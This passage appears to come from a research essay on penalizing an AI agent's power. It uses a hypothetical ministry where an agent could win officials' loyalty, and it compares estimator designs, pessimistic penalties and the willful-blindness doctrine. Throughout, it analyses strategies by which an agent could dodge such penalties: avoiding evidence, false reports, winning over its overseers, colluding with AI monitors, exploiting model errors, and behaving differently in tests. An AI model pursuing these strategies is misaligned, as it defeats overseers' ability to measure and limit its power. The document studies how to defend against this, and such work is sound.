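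The design helps against false reports because its dataset records most text as claims. Suppose the agent reports that C refused a request, and C had a 50% chance of being loyal before the report. If loyal officials never refuse and disloyal ones always do, a model that takes the report as fact will lower its estimate of C's loyalty to zero. A Predictor would record only that the agent *said* C refused. If the agent always reports real refusals, but also reports a refusal 80% of the time when C complied, the correct estimate is 0.4 / 0.9, or about 44%. The report lowers the estimate only slightly, as it should when the source has a reason to mislead. But the Predictor has to know how often the agent makes false reports to reach that figure.

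Overseers can also collect their own evidence. They could log messages automatically, before the agent can delete them, and send test requests in the agent's name. If C grants nine out of ten, the model has data on his compliance even if the agent never writes to him. Testing whether C would disobey a shutdown order requires a drill that he believes is real, which is harder to arrange and involves deceiving him.

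### When the overseer is loyal to the agent

A human overseer may be one of the people whose loyalty is supposed to count toward the penalty. Suppose the agent's true power is 1, and an impartial overseer would report 1 but one who favors the agent would report 0.2. Winning over the overseer makes the agent more powerful but lowers its penalty from λ to 0.2λ, so the agent has more to gain from this person's loyalty than from almost anyone else's. The overseer need not be dishonest, because someone who has worked happily with the agent for years may sincerely think of it as a harmless assistant.

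One reply is to divide the job among several overseers. Hendrycks and Mazeika list separation of duties among the standard principles of safe design, meaning that no single agent can control or misuse a system alone. Suppose a penalty uses reports from three overseers, each of whom favors the agent by understating its power 20% of the time, independently of the others. The middle report is too low only if at least two overseers understate the agent's power, which happens about 10% of the time. The highest report is too low only if all three do, which happens 0.8% of the time. But if the penalty uses the highest report, one hostile or careless overseer can make the agent useless by overstating its power.

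The weakest assumption in this calculation is that each overseer is won over independently, because whatever wins over one, such as years of good service, will probably work on the others. Overseers who never deal with the agent and serve only short terms would be harder to win over, but they would also know less about the office.

If a predictor replaces the overseers, the agent can't appeal directly to their loyalty, but people still choose the predictor's training data and decide when to retrain it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* acknowledges that someone could engineer the data so that even an honest predictor leads to harm, and its proof does not cover this danger. An AI estimator is also not necessarily neutral. Hendrycks and Mazeika warn that power-seeking systems have incentives to collude with other AI systems and to overpower their monitors.

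### The designs compared

The table sets the designs side by side. The last column assumes that each one works as its designers intend.

| Design | Who trains it, and on what | Incentive it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen predictor | Designers, on records from before the agent starts work | To stay ignorant; to distort the estimate through training or new data | Outdated estimates; fixed errors that the agent can exploit |
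| Separate predictor, retrained regularly | Designers, on new records as they arrive | To stay ignorant; to lower predictions through the penalty's gradient | Secrecy; influence over the records |
| Overseer's judgment | Nobody; the overseer relies on reports, interviews and elicitation | To stay ignorant; to alter a learned estimator | Secrecy; persuasion; winning over the overseer |
| Dedicated estimators (Hendrycks and Mazeika) | Not specified | To stay ignorant, if they are independent of the agent | Secrecy; exploitable errors; exaggerated needs; collusion |
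| Scientist AI | LawZero, on a fixed dataset that records most text as claims | The estimator's own incentive to shape outcomes | The agent's incentive to hide evidence or exploit errors; knowledge the Predictor cannot express |
| Direct learning (Everitt and colleagues) | The agent, on the overseer's data, with a rule of interpretation from designers | To hide evidence from the overseer, if the overseer uses it only for the penalty | A wrong rule of interpretation; distortion of the agent's own estimates |
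| Counterfactual estimate (Everitt and colleagues) | The agent, by learning how the overseer forms estimates | To influence the overseer's actual estimate | Evidence that would not appear under the safe policy; distortion of the agent's own predictions |

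## Can ignorance be made to count against the agent?

A penalized agent can benefit from gaps in the evidence about its power, whether they are in its own model or in an independent one. Designers could reverse this with a pessimistic penalty, which assumes the agent has any power that the evidence leaves uncertain.

### Penalties for power the agent cannot rule out

Suppose the agent thinks there is a 30% chance that official C is loyal. Under the earlier rule, which imposed a penalty of 10 only when that probability exceeded 50%, the agent did better not to find out. Now suppose the penalty applies unless the probability is below 5%. The agent incurs the penalty while it remains unsure. If it learns the truth, there is a 70% chance that C is not loyal and the penalty disappears, so the expected penalty falls to 3. The agent would therefore give up as much as 7 in task reward to find out.

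A small motive for ignorance remains. At a belief of 0.04 the agent pays nothing, and finding out would raise its expected penalty to 0.4. The agent can also still gain by stopping early, this time as soon as its belief drops just below 0.05. If p is the starting belief and t is the threshold, its expected penalty is about

10 · (p − t) / (1 − t)

This comes to 2.6, compared with 3 for an agent that always investigates to the end. Lowering the threshold reduces the benefit of stopping early. At a threshold of zero the benefit disappears, but then no amount of fallible evidence could remove the penalty.

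A smooth penalty avoids both problems. For example, designers could use

penalty = λ · min(1, p + √(p · (1 − p)))

The square root is the standard deviation of a yes-or-no fact with probability p. It is zero when the agent is certain and largest when p is 0.5. At a belief of 0.3, the penalty is about 0.76λ before the agent learns the truth and 0.3λ on average afterward. The penalty is concave in p, so evidence about C can never raise the expected penalty, whatever the agent's initial belief.

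In the example with officials A and B, a pessimistic penalty would count all the power the agent has, including power it doesn't know how to use. The penalty would then be λ whether or not the agent knows who is loyal, and finding out would only improve its chance of getting a signature.

### Discounts for an uncertain model

Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, studies agents that do not resist correction and gives a reason for pessimism unrelated to power. He argues that any powerful agent with an imperfect world model should estimate how uncertain each prediction is and discount the predicted utility accordingly. Otherwise, the agent has an incentive to exploit "prediction noise in the weak parts of its world model".

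Suppose the model predicts a utility of 1 for a familiar plan, give or take 0.1, and 1.3 for an untried one, give or take 0.5. The untried plan looks better, perhaps only because the model is wrong about it. If the agent subtracts each plan's margin of error, the plans score 0.9 and 0.8, and it chooses the familiar one.

The same reasoning applies to a power penalty, where an agent would look for predictions that are too low. Suppose it can win over either C or D. The penalty model predicts that C would comply 20% of the time, give or take 50 percentage points, and that D would comply 50% of the time, give or take 10. Based on these predictions alone, winning over C brings the lower penalty. If designers add the margins of error, the figures become 70% for C and 60% for D, so winning over D brings the lower penalty.

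Holtman's discount lowers an uncertain utility, so uncertainty counts against the agent if designers apply the discount to the whole penalized reward. If they discount the estimate of power instead, C's figure falls from 20% to zero, and the agent gains even more from uncertainty than before.

Designers also have to choose which kind of uncertainty to penalize. If C decides every request by tossing a coin, and the agent knows this, the agent can't predict the result of each request but has nothing left to learn about C. A penalty for that unpredictability would punish the agent for a fact it can't change. To encourage investigation, the penalty should rise with the agent's uncertainty about how often C complies.

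A pessimistic penalty adds the model's margin of error to its estimate of the agent's power, so it works only on uncertainty that the model can represent. A crude model may assume that every official complies exactly 10% of the time, which leaves no margin of error to add. A model that leaves out the possibility of an official disobeying his minister can't represent uncertainty about it either. And if designers train the model together with the agent, training can shrink the margin of error as easily as the estimate, so the margin may become too small. A pessimistic penalty therefore needs a model whose training the penalty does not influence.

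Holtman makes this suggestion in a single paragraph of his paper and gives no method for estimating the uncertainty. His simulations do not test the suggestion, because the agents in them know their world perfectly.

Cohen (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, develops a more formal version. His idealized agent considers a set of world models and maximizes its expected reward in whichever of them is worst for it. A single number controls how large the set is, and so how pessimistic the agent is. With an own-power penalty, such an agent would choose the policy π that maximizes

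min over models M of E_M[ R − λ · Power | π ]

The agent would then have to plan for C's loyalty as long as one model in the set includes it. Cohen proves that, under an assumption about the class of models, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will, with high probability, not cause "unprecedented events". Designers don't have to specify which events worry them. An official ignoring an order to shut down the agent might be one such event, if that has never happened before.

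### When a pessimistic agent pays not to know

Pessimism can also bring back the motive for ignorance. In *When Ignorance is Bliss*, Grünwald and Halpern (2014) show that an agent that represents its uncertainty as a set of probability distributions may do better to ignore relevant information. Their example is a doctor deciding whether a patient has flu or tuberculosis, who then learns the patient's address. The doctor knows the disease may be more common in some neighborhoods but has no idea which.

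In the simplest case, an agent has to guess whether Y is 0 or 1, and it loses 1 if it guesses wrong. It knows that Y is 1 with probability 1/3, so if it always guesses 0, its expected loss is 1/3.

Before guessing, the agent observes X, which is also 0 or 1, but it knows nothing about how X relates to Y. X might always equal Y, always be the opposite, or be unrelated to it. So once the agent has seen X, every probability from 0 to 1 that Y is 1 is consistent with what it knows. This effect, called dilation, happens whichever value of X the agent sees.

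An agent that now guards against the worst case will toss a coin. Guessing either 0 or 1 could give it an expected loss as high as 1, while tossing a coin guarantees an expected loss of 1/2. That is worse than the 1/3 it could have had without seeing X, so before the observation the agent would accept up to 1/6 in extra loss to avoid seeing X. Grünwald and Halpern credit Seidenfeld (2004) with noting that such an agent would accept a loss to avoid information.

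Good's theorem, by which free evidence never lowers expected utility, doesn't apply here because it assumes the agent's uncertainty is a single probability distribution, and this agent's isn't. The theorem also requires that the agent will later act as it now plans to, and this agent won't. Before it sees the evidence, its best plan is to guess 0 whatever it sees, but once it has seen X, it tosses a coin.

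In the office, let C be loyal with probability 1/3, and let the penalty be λ times the highest probability of loyalty that the evidence allows. The agent could read C's file to learn which of two departments C trained in, but nobody knows how training relates to loyalty. The penalty is λ/3 before the agent reads the file and λ afterward, because everyone from the listed department might be loyal. The penalty rises to λ whichever department is listed, so the agent would give up as much as 2λ/3 in task reward to avoid reading the file.

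Three details of a pessimistic penalty determine whether it has this flaw:

- **How it represents uncertainty.** The 0.05 threshold and the smooth penalty both start from a single probability, so dilation does not affect them.
- **When it considers the worst case.** The flaw appears when designers look for the worst case again after each observation. They could instead fix a rule in advance and judge it by its average result in the worst distribution. In this example, they could keep the penalty at λ/3 whatever the file contains, until they have evidence about how training relates to loyalty.
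- **What the set contains.** Dilation is complete here because the set includes every possible relationship between training and loyalty. If it includes only some of them, Grünwald and Halpern find that ignoring the information may or may not be best, depending on the details.

Experts disagree about what this result implies. Seidenfeld took it as a reason not to guard against the worst case after each observation. Grünwald and Halpern also prefer other rules, but they defend ignoring the information as a reasonable choice. On either view, an overseer has reason to avoid a penalty that recalculates the worst case whenever new evidence arrives.

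Using a single probability is also risky if designers choose the prior for convenience. In another of Grünwald and Halpern's examples, X and Y are unrelated, and wrongly guessing 1 costs 1.4 times as much as wrongly guessing 0. An agent that starts with a standard uniform prior and sees four cases will find a false pattern and guess 1 about 35% of the time. Its expected loss is about 14% higher than if it had ignored X. The problem fades as the agent sees more data, but data about rare kinds of loyalty may accumulate very slowly.

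### Rewards for understanding potential impact

Designers could reward knowledge instead of penalizing ignorance. In an informal proposal on an online forum, an agent would learn how to maximize its impact so that it can avoid doing so. It would earn reward for understanding how much it could influence the world and lose reward for the influence it actually has.

In the example of A and B, at λ = 3 and with a signature worth 2, the agent did 0.5 better not knowing who was loyal. Suppose it now earns a bonus for correctly telling the overseer which official is loyal. An agent that guesses earns the bonus half the time, so knowledge adds only half the bonus to its expected reward. The bonus must therefore exceed 1 for the agent to prefer finding out. The bonus also gives the agent a reason to share what it knows, which a penalty alone does not.

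But the overseer has to be able to check the answers. That is possible in a simulated office, or when an official's response later becomes known, but hard when the answers are about loyalty that nobody has tested.

The proposal grew out of an idea for splitting a world model into one part that predicts what happens without the agent and another that predicts what the agent's actions add. Its proposer worried that small faults in the representation might make the idea unworkable, and that it could miss unobserved effects, long-term effects and the creation of other agents. If the model describes the ministry only as queues and processing times, the agent could predict its effect on every queue and collect the full bonus while knowing nothing about who would obey it. Rewarding knowledge of power helps only if the model represents that power, so the reward cannot correct a model that is too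 coarse.

Another open question was whether an agent can predict its potential impact without trying actions that might have a large impact. The author thought it could, because people do this with their own predictive models. That seems optimistic for some loyalties, because C himself may not know whether he would defy his minister until he has to choose.

### Deliberate ignorance in the law

Under the long-standing doctrine of willful blindness, a court can treat someone who deliberately avoids learning a fact as if they knew it. The US Supreme Court set out a test for this in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011; full opinion on FindLaw).

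SEB, a French company, had patented a deep fryer whose outer surface stays cool. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer owned by Global-Tech, bought one in Hong Kong, where the fryers carried no US patent markings, and copied everything except its cosmetic features. Pentalpha then hired an attorney to check whether it could sell its fryer, but did not tell him that it had copied SEB's, and he did not find the patent. Pentalpha sold the fryers to American retailers, and SEB sued it for inducing them to infringe the patent. The Court held that inducement requires knowledge of the infringement.

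The Court ruled that willful blindness satisfies this requirement and identified two conditions for it:

1. The person actually believes that the fact is very likely to be true.
2. The person deliberately does something to keep from finding out.

A reckless person merely knows of a substantial and unjustified risk, and a negligent person should have known of one but did not. The lower court had accepted "deliberate indifference" to a known risk. The Supreme Court rejected that standard because a known risk can fall well short of a high probability and indifference requires no active effort to avoid the truth. It still upheld the verdict, citing the defendant's decision to copy an unmarked fryer and, above all, its failure to tell the attorney about the copying.

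The Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* (2011) describes this as the first time the Court held that willful blindness can substitute for actual knowledge. Justice Kennedy, the only dissenter, objected that "willful blindness is not knowledge" and that whether the two are equally blameworthy is a hard moral question. He would have let juries infer actual knowledge from conduct, including attempts to get rid of evidence.

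For an agent, the equivalent rule would set the penalty as if the agent had found out. Return to A and B, where a signature is worth 2. An agent that finds out who is loyal gets 2 − λ, and one that avoids finding out gets 1 − λ/2. If the overseer detects the avoidance with probability d and then applies the full penalty, the ignorant agent gets

1 − λ/2 − d · λ/2

The agent then prefers to find out whenever λ is below 2 / (1 − d). With no detection, the limit is 2, as before. If the overseer detects half of all avoidance, the limit rises to 4, and with perfect detection the agent always prefers to find out. The rule also does not penalize ignorance that exists only because there is no evidence to find, while a pessimistic penalty would.

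To apply the Court's test, an overseer would have to detect both the agent's belief and its avoidance of learning more. Detecting the belief is the elicitation problem again. Because the test requires belief in a high probability, it would also exclude an agent that thinks there is a 30% chance that C is loyal, so designers would probably need a lower standard. The test fits A and B better, since the agent is certain that one of them would obey it.

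Avoidance may be easier to detect in an agent than in a person. A jury cannot rerun Pentalpha's decision without the patent law, but an overseer can train copies of an agent with and without the penalty and give them the same opportunity to look at the evidence. If 90% of the copies trained without the penalty look, and only 30% of those trained with it do, the penalty is discouraging them. If 5% look in both groups, the agents are neglecting the evidence for some other reason. The comparison requires repeated training, and it could miss avoidance if the agents behave differently in tests.

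This experiment would measure the effect of an incentive, not a state of mind. That is an advantage because training may produce an agent that never looks, without believing anything about C or deciding to avoid him. Such an agent would meet neither of the Court's conditions, even though the penalty caused its ignorance. An AI version of the doctrine should therefore cover avoidance that training produces as well as avoidance the agent plans.

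### The risk of inaction

A pessimistic penalty can stop an agent from doing useful work when the agent can rule out very little. Suppose writing to a new official is worth 2, but the letter might win him over. If the agent cannot show that the chance of winning him over is below 5%, it is penalized 10, so it does not write and never gets the evidence that might have shown the letter to be harmless.

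Cohen acknowledges that pessimism discourages exploration, so his agent can defer to a mentor, either a person or an existing policy known to be safe. He proves that the agent's performance eventually approaches or exceeds the mentor's, while the probability that it defers falls toward zero. In the office, a human secretary could answer unfamiliar letters while the agent watches. But the agent would mostly learn how officials treat the secretary, and may learn little about who would obey the agent itself.

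A penalty on the level of power causes a different problem. If the agent is penalized 10 for C whichever letter it chooses, the penalty gives it no reason to prefer one. But the agent can escape the penalty by having C transferred or dismissed, even if C was never loyal to it.

The problem grows with the number of people. Suppose a ministry has 100 officials, each with a 4% chance of being loyal, independently of the others. None crosses the 5% threshold, but the chance that at least one is loyal is about 98%. To keep that chance below 5%, designers would have to require each official's probability of loyalty to be at most about 1 in 2,000.

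### Investigating people's loyalties

An agent that has to rule out loyalty will investigate people. Suppose it starts with a 0.3 probability that each of the ministry's 100 officials is loyal, and loyal officials refuse 10% of its requests while disloyal ones refuse 90%. One refusal lowers the probability that an official is loyal to about 0.045. But after three refusals from every official, the chance that at least one is loyal is still about 5.7%. Even if everyone refused every time, the agent would need more than 300 test requests to be confident that none is loyal.

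Some of these tests would be unpleasant. To learn whether C would defy his minister, the agent might read C's private messages, question his colleagues or stage an emergency. It might also make an outrageous request just to get a refusal, which would lower the penalty if the model does not distinguish outrageous requests from ordinary ones. Asking for favors can even create the loyalty the agent is supposed to rule out.

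Holtman describes a similar excess in a different setting. In one simulation, his car-factory agent is offered extra petrol cars if it removes the part of its reward function that makes it accept correction. It refuses four cars but accepts six. With a penalty of 10,000 for any change to the reward function, it refuses 5,004 cars and accepts 5,006. Holtman warns that in a richer world, too high a penalty would make the agent divert resources to protect its reward function from unlikely hazards, such as giant meteorites. By analogy, a heavy pessimistic penalty could make an agent spend most of its effort ruling out unlikely loyalties.

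He adds that a very high penalty makes the agent easy to threaten. An attacker who demands two cars in return for leaving the reward function alone will get them, even if the threat is not very credible. Under a pessimistic penalty, an official could threaten to put himself at the agent's service. Unless the agent could bring the probability that he was serious below 5%, it would give up as much as 10 to make him withdraw the offer.

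Successful investigation also makes the agent more capable. In the threshold example, the agent has a 30% chance of discovering that C is loyal. It then receives the same penalty of 10 as before, but now it knows whom to ask. Designers could limit this by letting separate evaluators investigate and by reducing the penalty only for evidence from approved sources. The agent would then have less reason to investigate people itself, but the officials would still have to undergo the tests.
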